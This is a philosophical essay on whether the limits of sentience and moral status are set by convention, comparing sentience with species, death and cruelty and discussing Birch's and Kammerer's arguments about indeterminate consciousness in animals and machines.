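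Learning where a judgement came from can undermine it as well. Muehlhauser suspects that people are more likely to attribute moral status to something with a human-like face, although few would accept a face as a legitimate criterion. Someone who discovers that this is why she cares about a doll will usually stop thinking that the doll matters. Food preferences are different, since a man who learns that he likes ice cream because of childhood holidays has no reason to stop liking it.

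This is a good reason to deny that judgements of relevance are arbitrary in the way a mere preference is, but it doesn't give them a foundation that everyone must accept, because each reason depends on a further judgement, such as that it matters whether a being has something to lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that advocates of reflective equilibrium have offered it as an account of justification, not of truth. Some philosophers instead treat certain moral intuitions as foundations, while allowing that people may have to revise even those. The intuition that agony is bad is a natural candidate, and the owner presumably shares it, since he thinks it is bad for a dog to break its leg.

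He might still find a relevant difference between dogs and shrimp. Suppose he says that suffering requires keeping track of one's own states, which dogs do and shrimp don't. If he has considered the alternatives and is willing to apply this rule to every animal and machine, nobody can accuse him of acting on mere preference on grounds of consistency. But suppose biologists then discover that shrimp do keep track of their own states. He was relying on the rule if he accepts that his shrimp suffer, but on his wish to leave them out if he immediately starts looking for some other feature they lack.

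## Other concepts whose limits are partly decided

Like the owner of the shrimp farm, taxonomists and doctors have to choose criteria. Taxonomists decide which populations make up a species, and doctors decide how high blood pressure must be to count as a disease. Hardly anyone thinks they are merely expressing a preference. Conventionalists can argue by analogy that people who decide what counts as sentient needn't be doing so either.

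Some analogies prove very little, such as the comparison in Anthis's *What is sentience?* (2018) between being conscious and being a mountain. Mount Davidson in San Francisco is 282 metres high, and nobody could find out whether it is a mountain without first deciding how high mountains have to be. Anthis thinks people would choose the figure for convenience or to match their intuitions. That is good enough for classifying hills, but convenience is a poor reason for denying a creature moral protection. The conventionalist needs concepts whose limits people set for a weightier purpose, one they already had and can use to tell a good limit from a bad one. Six concepts might fit this description.

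| Concept | What the facts settle | What people decide | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Which populations interbreed, face the same pressures or share an ancestor | Which of these relations makes a species | Explaining evolution |
| Legal adulthood | A person's date of birth, and how judgement develops with age | The birthday that counts | Protecting the young without holding back adults |
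| High blood pressure | A patient's blood pressure, and how the risk of a stroke rises with it | The figure at which disease begins | Finding people whom treatment would help |
| Death | Which functions of the heart, lungs and brain have stopped | Which loss counts as death | Disputed |
| Justice | What people have, and how institutions treat them | Which principles of fairness apply | Settling people's claims on each other |
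| Cruelty | What someone did to a victim, and with what effect | How much harm or indifference is too much | Protecting victims |

### Species

"Gold" was once a vague word too. Chemists then found that the samples that were clearly gold shared an atomic number, which left little to decide. They found that jade was two chemical kinds, but people kept using one word for both, for commercial and cultural reasons. Biologists also found more than one answer to what makes a species, and Chin describes three that are now in use. Some biologists group populations that interbreed, others group populations that respond to the same environmental pressures, and others go by common ancestry. The resulting groups overlap but are not the same. Polar bears and brown bears, for example, can have fertile young together, although they live and hunt in very different ways.

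Biologists choose which relation the word "species" stands for in their work, though they don't choose whether two populations interbreed. What they want to explain gives them a reason for their choice. Someone who studies sexual reproduction has good reason to go by interbreeding, while someone who studies adaptation may do better to go by environmental pressures. All three concepts have succeeded in different research programmes. Chin argues that the best explanation is that biologists are entitled to choose among them, and he rejects the alternatives that some biologists are in error or that they have all been lucky.

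He sets two conditions for such a choice. Researchers must have found more than one overlapping kind among their examples, and each kind must correspond to a real structure that explains something the others don't. A vague boundary isn't enough by itself. These conditions would rule out a "species" consisting of the animals one farmer owns, because ownership explains nothing about how they evolved.

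### Chin's case for stipulating consciousness

Chin proposes that scientists may treat consciousness the same way, a method he calls "empirically constrained stipulation". Each group would use the word for whichever pattern of brain activity it studies. Scientists who study brief, local activity could then classify some late-stage human foetuses as conscious. Global workspace theorists, who hold that a conscious brain shares information widely among its parts, could classify creatures without longer-lasting, widespread activity as non-conscious. Chin considers four objections to this proposal.

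One objection is that stipulation is bad science. Felipe De Brigard and Jesse Prinz warn that people who invent definitions of consciousness "settle crucial questions by fiat". Ned Block thinks anyone who believes consciousness has a scientific nature should not define it by a decision. Chin answers that biologists' choices haven't kept them from making discoveries. Different groups investigate different structures, which exist whatever anyone calls them, and the same would be true of patterns in the brain. He admits he has examined only some practices in biology, and that neuroscientists know much less about the brain's structures than biologists know about evolution. He claims only that stipulation is a legitimate response to finding several kinds, and leaves open whether it is the best one.

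Stipulation may also seem to presuppose a theory of vagueness. Deciding how to use "conscious" makes sense if the word is vague because speakers never settled its exact meaning, or because its limits shift with context. But the decision seems irrelevant if the word already has a hidden exact boundary, or if the world itself is indefinite. Chin replies that his argument rests on what biologists do, whichever theory of vagueness is true. He is willing to say either that cases science can reclassify were never truly vague, or that vagueness has several sources, since philosophers have built their theories on heaps and bald men and mostly ignored borderline cases in science. Even if the boundary is hidden, scientists could stop using the word for a kind they can never identify and start using it for one they can.

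One objection to this last answer is that they would be changing the subject. Block says that after any such decision we could still ask whether a reclassified creature's "consciousness" feels the same as ours. Chin replies with two examples from the history of science. Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" referred partly to each of two quantities, which physicists distinguished only after Einstein. Some physicists then kept the word for one quantity and some for the other, and both groups were still studying what Newton had studied. In Philip Kitcher's example, Joseph Priestley's early uses of "dephlogisticated air" referred to nothing, because phlogiston doesn't exist, but some of his later uses referred to oxygen, the breathable gas in his experiments. In both cases the new use grew out of the old one. Chin concedes that these are abstract models and that they deal only with what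 a word refers to, not with its meaning.

The example of mass answers Block only if consciousness resembles mass in the relevant way. Once physicists had separated the two quantities, they had no reason to ask which one was "really" mass. A phenomenal realist thinks there is a further question about how brain activity feels. Field's example gives her no reason to drop that question.

The fourth objection is that stipulation is absurd for subjective experience, because from the inside it seems obvious that you either have experience or you don't. Chin answers Chalmers's remark about the mouse and also questions how much we can learn from introspection. He draws on Brian Loar's idea that we grasp pain directly by feeling it, but that this need not reveal what pain consists of, even though we expect it to. Introspection therefore has no special authority on whether experience has definite limits.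 And even if your own experience is definite, it doesn't follow that every creature's is. Chin suggests, as a hypothesis for psychologists to test, that people think first of familiar species that clearly are or aren't conscious, and then assume that the cases of frogs and octopuses must be just as clear.

These answers show that scientists may sometimes decide what "conscious" refers to, but they help less with moral status. Chin mentions that people might classify a borderline creature as conscious to express moral concern for it, but he deliberately gives this no weight. In his account, scientists choose according to what they want to explain. He also says that the conditions for stipulation don't yet hold for artificial consciousness. A robot duplicate might share our functional organisation but not our biology, and nobody knows whether that shared organisation would play a part in any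 scientific explanation.

Two laboratories can also use "conscious" differently indefinitely, as long as each defines it. A mouse is no worse off if one laboratory's papers call it conscious and the other's don't. But a legislator who has to decide whether mice need anaesthetics can't adopt both answers, and the laboratories' research interests give her no reason to prefer either, though her own values might. Chin distinguishes having sensations, such as pain, from being aware of one's own mental states and from reflecting on them as one's own. If surgery is bad for a mouse because of the pain, the legislator has a reason to use sensation as her criterion, which on his account infants and dogs already meet. But that reason is a value judgement, which she couldn't have got from studying mice.

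### Birthdays and blood pressure

The law contains many limits that people set for practical reasons. In 1970 England lowered the age of majority from 21 to 18, though 18-year-olds were no wiser than before. No scientist could have discovered the right age, because judgement develops gradually, and faster in some people than in others. But 18 was a defensible choice, and 8 would not have been. People already wanted to protect children from debts they don't understand and to let adults run their own lives, so they could judge how well a given age would serve those aims. Different aims can justify different ages, which is why an American can vote at 18 but can't buy alcohol until 21.

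A mature 17-year-old may still complain that she is as sensible as many adults. A similar complaint could be made on behalf of system 49 in the ranking. But everyone who lives long enough reaches the age of adulthood, while a shrimp excluded by a limit based on suffering stays excluded.

Disease shows how evidence can guide a decision without settling it. In 2017 American heart specialists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140 over 90 to 130 over 80, so millions more people were classed as having a disease though their bodies hadn't changed. The risk of a stroke rises gradually with blood pressure, so no measurement could show where the disease begins. But the specialists could use trials to estimate how many strokes and heart attacks treatment would prevent, and weigh that against the treatment's cost and side effects. Some other medical bodies looked at much the same evidence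 and kept the old threshold. The two sides disagreed about whether the benefit was worth the burden, and both could give reasons.

Having a purpose before choosing a definition is not enough, though. In 1851 the American physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that a disease he called "drapetomania" caused enslaved people to run away. His definition served a purpose that slaveholders already had, because it made escape, a reasonable response to slavery, look like a symptom. The owner of the shrimp farm has a prior purpose too. He wanted to make money before he thought about suffering, and a criterion that excludes shrimp helps him do that.

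Neither purpose is related to why the concept matters. People care whether a condition is a disease because they want to help patients, and Cartwright's definition did nothing for the people he called ill. Similarly, people care whether an animal suffers because of what suffering is like for the animal or, in an illusionist's terms, what it does to the animal. The owner's profits are irrelevant to whether the animal suffers. A decision about a limit is therefore more than mere preference if some limits serve the concept's own purpose better than others and people can tell which ones do before they decide.

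### Who counts as dead

This test is harder to apply to death, because people disagree about the purpose. For most of history they had little to decide, since when the heart, lungs or brain failed, the others soon failed too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*, this changed in the 1950s, when ventilators made it possible to keep blood and oxygen moving through patients whose brain injuries would previously have killed them.

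In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat patients as dead if they were in "irreversible coma", its term for what is now called brain death. Hospitals were worried about soaring costs and useless treatment, and surgeons had begun to transplant hearts. A doctor who took such a patient off a ventilator or removed the patient's heart risked a homicide charge while the law still considered the patient alive. DT Next's *Life after death*, a reprinted New York Times essay by the cardiologist Sandeep Jauhar and two colleagues, quotes an early draft in which the committee wrote of a "great need" for the organs of the hopelessly comatose. The committee removed the sentence after a reviewer objected.

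Only 27 states adopted brain death as a legal definition in the 1970s (The New Yorker, 2001), so a patient could be legally dead in one state but not in another. The Uniform Determination of Death Act of 1980 gave the states a model for a common rule. Under the act, a person is dead if circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if all functions of the entire brain have.

The facts rule out many answers here. Someone who is talking is alive on every standard, and doctors can be wrong about whether a particular brain has stopped working. People decide only which loss counts as death. Those who chose the loss of brain function had a biological reason. They thought the brain coordinates the rest of the body, so a body without a working brain is no longer a functioning organism. Later evidence weakened this reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some brain-dead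 bodies on ventilators have healed wounds and fought infections, and that a few have matured sexually or sustained a pregnancy. In many patients with this diagnosis, the hypothalamus, a part of the brain, also still regulates a hormone, although the act requires all the brain's functions to have stopped.

The word "irreversibly" involves a decision too. Surgeons who take organs after a patient's heart has stopped usually wait about five minutes, by which time the heart won't restart by itself. A machine might still restart it, but nobody will use one, because the patient or family has decided against further treatment. Supporters of this practice say the loss is permanent and the patient is dead. Critics say a person can't be dead yet if doctors could still revive them.

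The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states, set up a 13-member committee in 2021 to address these problems (Advisory Board, 2022). The committee gave up in 2023. *The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary in the Hastings Center Report, attributes the deadlock to evidence that biological life can continue for years after a diagnosis of brain death. The Commission's *Drafting Committees* page lists the project as "not currently active".

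People still argue over where to put the line. In their July 2025 essay, Jauhar and his colleagues say the law should count irreversibly comatose patients on life support as dead. They say that about 15 Americans die every day waiting for a transplant. They also argue that consciousness, memory and desire matter most in a life, so a person who has lost them for good has ceased to exist. According to Townhall, Jauhar wrote on X that death is "also a social choice".

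Their second reason concerns the patient, but the first concerns other people. Saving lives is a far better aim than making money from shrimp, but it is just as irrelevant to whether someone is dead. If a shortage of organs were a reason to classify comatose patients as dead, it would also be a reason to classify healthy people as dead. *New Organ Transplant Rule Allows Organ Procurement Surgeons to Cause Brain Death* (Smith, 2026) defends the *dead donor rule*, which forbids surgeons to take vital organs from living patients or to kill anyone for their organs. The rule protects nobody if people can redefine death whenever they need more donors.

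Winston Chiong's account of death, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, limits the role of such purposes. He thinks death has no essence and is a cluster of features, such as unconsciousness, the absence of a heartbeat and physical decay. He first rejects any standard that gives an absurd result. A standard based only on the heart and lungs could, in principle, count a conscious person as dead. One based only on consciousness would count patients in a vegetative state as dead, although they breathe unaided and have cycles of sleeping and waking. Society can then choose among the remaining standards on practical grounds, and Chiong thinks the whole-brain standard does best. Like the method of sharpenings, his approach uses clear cases to rule out most of the options. The demand for organs could help decide between two acceptable standards, but it could never justify a standard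 that counts a sleeping person as dead.

People can also draw several lines between life and death. Amir Halevy and Baruch Brody suggested that organ donation, life insurance and the withdrawal of treatment might each need a different line. Critics reply that it would be confusing to call a grandmother partly dead. But the proposal is sensible if it means asking when a doctor may switch off a ventilator and when a surgeon may remove a heart, without assuming that the answers are the same.

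### Justice and cruelty

People can describe much of the benefit of setting a limit for high blood pressure or adulthood in non-moral terms, by counting strokes or unpaid debts. With justice, which Tomasik compares with consciousness on the website Reducing Suffering, the purpose itself is moral. Anthis gives freedom as a similar example. Asked whether the citizens of a democracy with heavy surveillance are free, people readily see that the answer depends on what "free" means.

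The comparison with justice won't persuade an opponent who believes in moral facts, because she thinks that people discover what justice requires and so won't accept that they decide its limits. The comparison does show that a dispute about values can be about more than preference. A politician who defends a tax as just has to explain why it is fair to the people who pay it, and can't simply say that he prefers it.

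Cruelty is a more useful comparison because some cases of it are so clear. Nobody who understands the word doubts that it is cruel to burn a cat for fun. It is less obvious whether it is cruel to keep a hen in a cage where she can't spread her wings. People who think it is can point to features the two cases share, such as the animal's distress and the person's indifference to it. Their opponents can argue that the hen is less distressed than she looks, or that the farmer has a better excuse. Both sides are applying to the hen the reasons they already accept about the cat.

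Such reasons can change where a society draws the line. The United States Constitution has prohibited "cruel and unusual punishments" since 1791, when flogging was common, and most Americans would now call flogging cruel. They came to believe that what was wrong with older tortures was also wrong with flogging, not that whips hurt more than their ancestors thought. This is a decision about the limits of a concept, and few people would describe it as a change of taste.

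### When the purpose is moral

Cruelty still differs from sentience in that someone who asks whether it is cruel to flog a man already knows that it hurts him. Because people know who the victims are, they can judge a definition of cruelty by how well it protects them. Judging a line around sentience by how much suffering it prevents would be circular, since the line itself determines whose suffering counts.

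Death involves a similar circle. The dead donor rule exists to protect living patients, but a surgeon can't use it to determine whether a brain-dead patient is alive. Chiong partly avoids this circle by starting from people who are clearly alive or clearly dead. A conventionalist can start from a clear case too, and describe her purpose as sparing other creatures whatever makes a broken leg bad for a dog. This purpose is moral, but it doesn't assume an answer about shrimp, and biologists could look for the same thing in them. It is incomplete, though, until she says what makes the broken leg bad. It might be bad because the injury disrupts everything else the dog is trying to do, or because the dog is aware of its own distress. A shrimp might have one of these features and lack the other.

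A creature may also have a stake in how it is classified, unlike a rock or a species, although individual animals can lose legal protection when taxonomists reclassify them. A patient wrongly declared dead may lose the rest of his life, so doctors try above all to avoid that mistake. A New Jersey resident can also refuse in advance to let doctors declare him dead on the basis of his brain alone, and in Japan the brain-based standard applies only to people who opt in to it for organ donation. Critics object that a killer could then be guilty of murder or only of assault, depending on what his victim believed about death. Still, these laws let people choose for themselves, whereas the owner of the farm is choosing for his shrimp.

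A phenomenal realist will say that this makes the analogy fail, because nobody should gain or lose moral protection through somebody else's decision about a word. But whether a shrimp has a stake depends on whether anything can be bad for it, which is in dispute, so a conventionalist can't assume that it has one. She can still say that if shrimp do share what makes a broken leg bad for a dog, then a criterion that leaves them out for the sake of profit defeats the purpose of having the concept. This gives her a reason, independent of her own preferences, to reject the owner's criterion.

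The comparisons with species and blood pressure are enough to refute the general claim that only preference is left when the facts don't settle where a line goes. Death and cruelty are closer comparisons for sentience, because they show that people can also reason about a limit when the purpose is moral and someone's life or pain is at stake. They don't show that the purpose of a line around sentience is definite enough for us to choose between rival criteria. The criteria for suffering give conflicting answers for most of the animals on Earth, while the standards for death differ mainly over a small number of hospital patients.

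## When rival criteria disagree about whole classes of beings

The people who argued about the ranking of a hundred systems agreed on the order. Suppose instead that two people agree about every human in pain but rank other creatures differently, because one goes by how a brain is built and the other by what it does. A hen might be at 90 on one list and at 10 on the other. Wherever the cutoff falls between 40 and 60, the hen counts on one list and doesn't count on the other, and the same may be true of most birds, fish and insects. This is the radical indeterminacy that Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, finds far more troubling than ordinary borderline cases.

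### One experience, two properties

Birch's argument is about materialists who think felt experience is a real, physical property. They admit that no description of a brain seems to capture what pain is like, but they attribute this to the special way people think about their own experiences. Birch argues that they can't say that whether a hen feels pain is a plain fact about the hen, though one would expect them to. Some leading defenders of this kind of materialism, including David Papineau and Peter Carruthers, have reached similar conclusions.

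People's beliefs usually help determine what their concepts refer to. Many people know that a platypus is a mammal that lays eggs, and this helps explain why their concept picks out platypuses. But if materialism is true, many common beliefs about experience are false, such as the belief that nothing physical could explain it. People also can't defer to experts, as they can about arthritis, because textbooks on consciousness refer readers back to their own experience. Birch concludes that the concept of experience can refer only by tracking whatever physical property is present when people judge that they are experiencing something, like the blue of the sky, and absent when they judge that they aren't, as with the digestion of their breakfast.

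But at least two properties fit this description, which Birch calls F and N. F is functional, and if the global workspace theory is right, it consists in making information available to many parts of the mind at once. N is the neural mechanism that does this in humans. It probably depends on the neocortex, which evolved after mammals had separated from other animals, so birds and octopuses almost certainly lack N. They may well have F, though. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene has written that it wouldn't surprise him if many birds and fish had evolved a similar workspace, and a robot could have one too.

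In humans N and F always occur together, so no human experience can show which of them the concept refers to. The philosopher Ned Block once assumed that one of them must be the right one and argued that nobody could find out which. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) reports that he now holds that we can't properly assess AI systems or simpler animals until we settle whether consciousness depends on computational roles, on biology or on both. Papineau, who first made the argument about N and F, thinks there is nothing to settle, and that even a complete account of the human brain and the hen's brain would not answer the question.

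Birch connects this with ethics through a cautious principle that if a being consciously experiences what is good or bad for it, its interests deserve higher priority than those of a being that behaves similarly but feels nothing. For many animals, the only doubt is whether they have such experiences. Birch describes an experiment in which Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injection site until a local anaesthetic took effect, and afterwards they avoided the chamber where they had been hurt and preferred the one where they had got relief. The octopuses evidently registered the injury as bad and acted on it. If "experience" could mean either F or N, no fact settles whether they experienced it, and so none settles what priority their interests deserve.

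### That sort of neighbourhood

Birch recounts an analogy that Carruthers uses to make a similar argument. A woman often remarks that a place is "that sort of neighbourhood", and all the places she says it about have little poverty and few guns. In another country, some neighbourhoods have little poverty but plenty of guns. To find out whether they are "that sort", we could show her pictures and see what she says. The equivalent for experience would be to let someone have an octopus's mental states and ask whether they are the same sort of thing as her own. Nobody can do this, and Carruthers thinks there is no fact about what she would say if she could.

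Nicholas Shea proposes settling what a concept refers to by looking at how people use it to make predictions. Suppose the woman expects litter to disappear quickly in that sort of neighbourhood, and she is usually right. If this is because the residents are well off, and not because of guns, then her phrase refers to the lack of poverty. People also make predictions about experience. They expect someone to remember what she consciously saw, and a person who has never seen colours to have trouble imagining them. Shea thinks "experience" refers to whatever makes these predictions succeed.

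Birch replies that this can't separate N from F, because N is how humans do F. If F and its links to memory explain why people remember what they consciously saw, then so do N and the neurons connecting it to the brain's memory systems. To separate them, we would need a successful prediction about a creature that has F without N, for example that an insect remembers what it consciously sees. But to count that prediction as a success, we would already have to assume that the insect sees consciously.

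Shea's proposal may do better with a different ambiguity, about how much detail a description of F should include, which worries Carruthers more. We can describe F loosely, as sharing information widely by any means, or in detail, as sharing it among the particular systems that humans have. Birch thinks that explaining how experience is linked to memory and imagination may require some of this detail but not the rest, which would favour a description that includes only what is required.

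### Why illusionists face the same choice

Kammerer, an illusionist himself, argues that illusionists have the same problem even though they don't believe in phenomenal consciousness. They say that introspection misrepresents something real in the brain. If they want that real thing to matter morally, they have to say what it is, and both N and F are candidates. Kammerer thinks illusionists and Birch's materialists are mostly using different words for the same states.

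He also stresses that no other species will have exactly what humans have. One animal may share information widely without a cortex, while another has a cortex but no language system for the information to reach. Whether either is similar enough to count will sometimes depend on what he calls a "semantic decision", which is unavoidably partly arbitrary. Conventionalists have always said this, but Birch and Kammerer show that the decision may concern most of the animal kingdom, not just a few borderline creatures.

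Dung thinks they exaggerate. Their argument works only if people's beliefs about experience do almost nothing to determine what "consciousness" refers to. Some materialists think the ordinary concept of consciousness is functional from the start and comes with many beliefs, such as that people who report seeing an object are usually conscious of it. People once picked out water as the clear, odourless liquid that freezes at zero degrees, and this was enough for the word to refer to H₂O. Dung says a rich enough set of beliefs about consciousness could likewise pick out F or N. He also argues that because philosophers and the public assume most creatures are either definitely conscious or definitely not, a correct analysis of the concept should imply this.

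In his reply, Kammerer imagines that he regularly meets a man called Bob. He is actually meeting identical twins, Elias and Ernest, who both introduce themselves as Bob and are never seen together. He is sure that Bob is one person, but that doesn't make "Bob" the name of one twin rather than the other. Similarly, everyone may assume that "conscious" refers to a single definite property when it fits two equally well.

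The richer beliefs don't help much either, because they conflict. Block imagined the people of China passing messages to copy the functional organisation of a brain. Many find it absurd that the nation as a whole would feel anything, which favours N. But many also think that Chalmers's patient would go on feeling pain if silicon chips replaced her neurons, which favours F. Philosophers disagree about which intuition is stronger, so Kammerer doubts that any shared weighting of them is part of the concept.

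He seems right that the concept doesn't settle the matter. But Birch mentions that this would be less alarming to a philosopher who defines consciousness by its function. For her, the word "consciousness" could mean either the function or the brain state that performs it in humans, and she would have to choose which meaning to use in ethics. Birch calls this an interesting problem and leaves it aside, but it is the problem that conventionalists have.

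### Four rules for unclear cases

People have to treat hens in some way, even if no fact settles what hens are owed. Birch therefore looks for a rule for how to act when an animal is neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

The most permissive rule adapts a proposal about moral obligations from *Indeterminate Oughts*, by J. Robert G. Williams (not the Williams who wrote about slippery slopes). The proposal is that people may do anything that isn't definitely wrong, as long as they stay consistent afterwards. Williams's main example in *Decision making under indeterminacy* illustrates the general difficulty. A selfish man named Alpha can make a cheap investment now that would greatly benefit a later person named Omega, but it is indeterminate whether Alpha will survive as Omega. If he will, he should invest, and if he won't, he would be wasting his money. By the same reasoning as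 in the moral case, Alpha could do either. But if he refuses on the ground that Omega is someone else, he can't later make plans for spending Omega's pension.

This rule lets people treat hens as conscious or as non-conscious, provided they don't switch. Birch's other three rules require people to treat unclear cases as conscious wherever the animals might suffer. One makes no distinction between clear and unclear cases, another gives absolute priority to clearly conscious animals, and the third gives those animals extra weight.

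The rules forbid hurting a dog for fun, but their verdicts differ when interests conflict. Suppose a barn is on fire and there is time to save either a dog or some hens. Each animal would suffer equally in the fire, the only aim is to prevent as much suffering as possible, and only mammals have N.

| Rule | A dog or one hen | A dog or two hens | A dog or a thousand hens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose freely, having chosen N | Dog | Dog | Dog |
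| Choose freely, having chosen F | Either | Hens | Hens |
| Treat unclear cases as conscious | Either | Hens | Hens |
| The same, with absolute priority for clear cases | Dog | Dog | Dog |
| The same, with clear cases counting ten times as much | Dog | Dog | Hens |

The free choice rule is too easy to satisfy. The owner of the shrimp farm could choose N, which leaves out all his shrimp, and then apply it consistently to every fish and robot he met. He would have done nothing wrong by this rule, even if he chose N to protect his profits. Williams admits that his proposal may cause "queasiness", because a single arbitrary choice can commit people to a long series of actions they would have thought wrong if they had chosen differently. Birch thinks "queasiness" is too weak a word. He says this might be tolerable if unclear cases were rare, but here the choice would govern every conflict between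 a mammal and a bird, fish or insect.

Philosophers also haven't settled the general question of when people may choose something that is neither definitely permissible nor definitely wrong. Bales (2017), in *Indeterminate permissibility and choiceworthy options*, gives a counterexample to two earlier accounts.

People might try to settle the matter by agreement instead. Dougherty (2016), in *Moral Indeterminacy, Normative Powers and Convention*, argues that we can sometimes remove moral indeterminacy by taking on obligations or by waiving our claims against each other, and that going along with a convention can be enough. He also says this has important limits, and one of them seems to exclude animals. People can take on an obligation to protect hens, but a hen can't waive whatever claim she has against them. An agreement among humans could therefore give hens more protection, but it couldn't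 justify giving them less.

Treating all unclear cases as conscious would protect the hens, but Birch objects that it ignores a real difference. If one animal is definitely conscious and another is an unclear case, and someone can save only one of them from torture, he thinks the obligation to the definitely conscious animal should come first. The rule can also demand a great deal. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, estimate that there are about ten quintillion insects. If each has just a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, and moral concern should be in proportion to that capacity, insects together count as much as ten trillion people, more than a thousand times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong take no stand on whether to accept this conclusion or give up the principles behind it. They are writing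 about uncertainty over which animals feel, but the same calculation applies to a rule that treats indeterminate cases as conscious.

Absolute priority prevents insects from outweighing everyone else by sheer number, but it is too extreme because it protects hens only when no mammal's interests are at stake. Read literally, it would require a rescuer to spare the dog a mild itch before saving the thousand hens. Extra weight is more moderate, but someone has to choose how much. A factor of 2,000 would be just enough to put humans back ahead of insects on the estimate above, and people would suspect that whoever proposed it chose it to get that result.

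### The reflective bird

Birch's main objection to most of these rules is a thought experiment. He imagines that a species of bird evolves the ability to examine its own mind and to think about ethics as well as humans do. The bird forms its own concept of experience by attending to its mental states. Like the human concept, it is indeterminate between F and the neural mechanism that performs F in the brains of the species that formed it. If the bird chooses the neural mechanism and then treats humans as if they felt nothing, it has made no mistake under the free choice rule.

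Giving clear cases absolute priority and giving them extra weight have much the same result. The bird would regard other birds as clear cases and humans as unclear ones, so it would put its own kind first or give them more weight. Birch calls this way of reasoning "taxonomic chauvinism". If it is disturbing to imagine a bird treating humans this way, humans should hesitate to treat hens the same way.

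This objection doesn't apply to the rule that treats all unclear cases as conscious, because a bird that followed it would give humans the same protection as birds. Birch rejects that rule because it ignores the difference between clear and unclear cases, but the bird example casts doubt on whether this difference matters. A tortured woman is a clear case in human terms and an unclear one in the bird's, and neither is mistaken about her. If being a clear case carried moral weight here, what she was owed would depend on whether a human or a bird was judging. It is more plausible that being a clear case matters when a creature is halfway between having a feature and lacking it than when the only question is whose neurons it resembles.

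The bird example also suggests an answer that conventionalists can give and Birch's materialists can't. His materialists want to know which property their concept already refers to, and N and F are tied on that question. They needn't be tied for a conventionalist, who wants to know which property there is reason to care about. Anyone who thinks the bird has no good reason to disregard humans must accept that having the wrong neurons isn't a good enough reason. The case of the patient with the silicon chips supports the same conclusion, since she loses N but keeps F. Frankish similarly says that fine details of neurons can matter a great deal, but only because of what they do.

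Someone who can't believe that a nation passing messages could suffer will still want to hold on to N. She would then have to explain what neurons contribute apart from what they do, and why that should matter morally. If she can't, she has lost an argument. Nobody loses an argument by failing to justify a taste, so the choice between N and F is not a mere preference. The defence from vagueness could not have shown this, because by itself it implies only that hens have moral status on some acceptable criteria and lack it on others.

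The choice between different versions of F is harder. Familiar cases rule out some of them. A version that required information to reach a language system would exclude dogs and newborn babies, which nearly everyone counts as able to suffer. But dogs don't help us choose between a version that requires only wide sharing of information and one that also requires the animal to weigh up its options, because they probably satisfy both. Some insects might satisfy only the first. Shea's test could show which version best explains memory and imagination, but that version might not capture what is bad about a broken leg.

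Birch has had to make decisions of this sort. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that his 2024 book *The Edge of Sentience* treats adult insects as serious candidates for sentience because they have a brain structure called the central complex, but leaves out larvae, in which it isn't fully developed. Birch calls this "not arbitrary", though he accepts that other experts could reasonably disagree. He is judging how much evidence should trigger precautions, not what suffering consists in, but a conventionalist probably couldn't give a better defence of a choice between versions of F.

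### Must moral status be determinate?

Kammerer uses the indeterminacy to argue against basing ethics on sentience. If materialism is true, it is often indeterminate whether a creature is sentient. But moral status has to be determinate, or at least we can't be satisfied with a view on which it ultimately isn't. So sentience can't be what gives creatures a special moral status.

The premise about moral status is the weak point. Kammerer supports it by saying that indeterminate status leads to troublingly arbitrary decisions, citing Birch's discussion of the rules. His argument therefore depends on the case that every rule is unacceptable, but the rule that includes all unclear cases survives the thought experiment about the bird. Kammerer also admits that people who don't believe in objective moral facts might accept indeterminate status, and that a full defence of the premise would take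 much more than he offers. Many conventionalists don't believe in such facts, and to them the premise will look like the objection they are trying to answer, that moral status must not depend on a choice.

Dung accepts a milder version of the premise. He doesn't mind a few borderline cases, but he thinks it would be unacceptable for the moral status of most animals to be indeterminate. He says that settling it by convention would make our obligations arbitrary too, at least to anyone drawn to moral realism. Since he also wants to keep the link between sentience and moral status, he recommends giving up the kind of materialism that Birch discusses. Birch refuses, saying that it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of the mind because it leaves ethics in a bleak position, and that the argument gives us at most a reason to hope that some other theory is true. Birch is right, because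 the difficulty of deciding what to do about hens is no evidence about how the concept of experience gets its meaning.

### Desires in place of feelings

Kammerer and Carruthers prefer to base moral status on something other than felt experience. Carruthers's *Sympathy and subjectivity* argues that animals could deserve sympathy even if their mental states had no felt quality, because the most basic harm to a mind is a thwarted desire. On this view, an animal's pain is bad because the animal wants the pain to stop and it continues.

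Basing moral status on desire has an advantage, because people understand desire mainly by what it does rather than by introspection. Nobody is tempted to say that only creatures with a neocortex can want food, so the neocortex criterion, N, no longer applies. Once desire is defined by its function, there is a fact about whether octopuses have desires, and researchers can investigate it by seeing what the animals will work for or avoid. Carruthers concludes that people who care about animals can carry on much as before. Kammerer thinks the change goes deeper, because people's confidence that animal pain is bad came partly from introspecting on their own pain, and he no longer trusts that introspection.

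But philosophers define desire in different ways, so someone still has to choose a definition. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe one theory on which wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening. This makes desire depend on feeling, so the question about sentience returns. On another theory they describe, wanting something means being disposed to bring it about. This is so broad that the program that plays Mario would count as wanting to reach the end of the level. Someone could also look for a theory between the two.

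Some evidence about humans makes the choice harder. Birch describes experiments by Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues in which larger sums of money motivated people more than smaller ones, even when the sums were shown too briefly to notice. Something in them apparently valued the money without their awareness. If that was a desire, it is not obvious that frustrating it would matter much. Birch makes the same point about reinforcement learning algorithms, programs that learn by assigning values to outcomes. Most people assume that these programs feel nothing, and don't think it wrong to prevent the outcomes they value. *Speciesism & Sentientism* similarly defends the importance of consciousness on the grounds that no non-conscious entity clearly has interests.

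Kammerer could answer that this intuition depends on the special importance people give to felt experience, which he disputes. That would be fair, but he would then have to say which desires matter and why. He suggests that something starts to matter to a creature when the creature desires it. He places desires on a scale from the simplest ways of valuing things, which some scientists attribute even to bacteria, up to those of humans who want something to flourish and also want to keep wanting this. He advises against looking for a sharp line on that scale.

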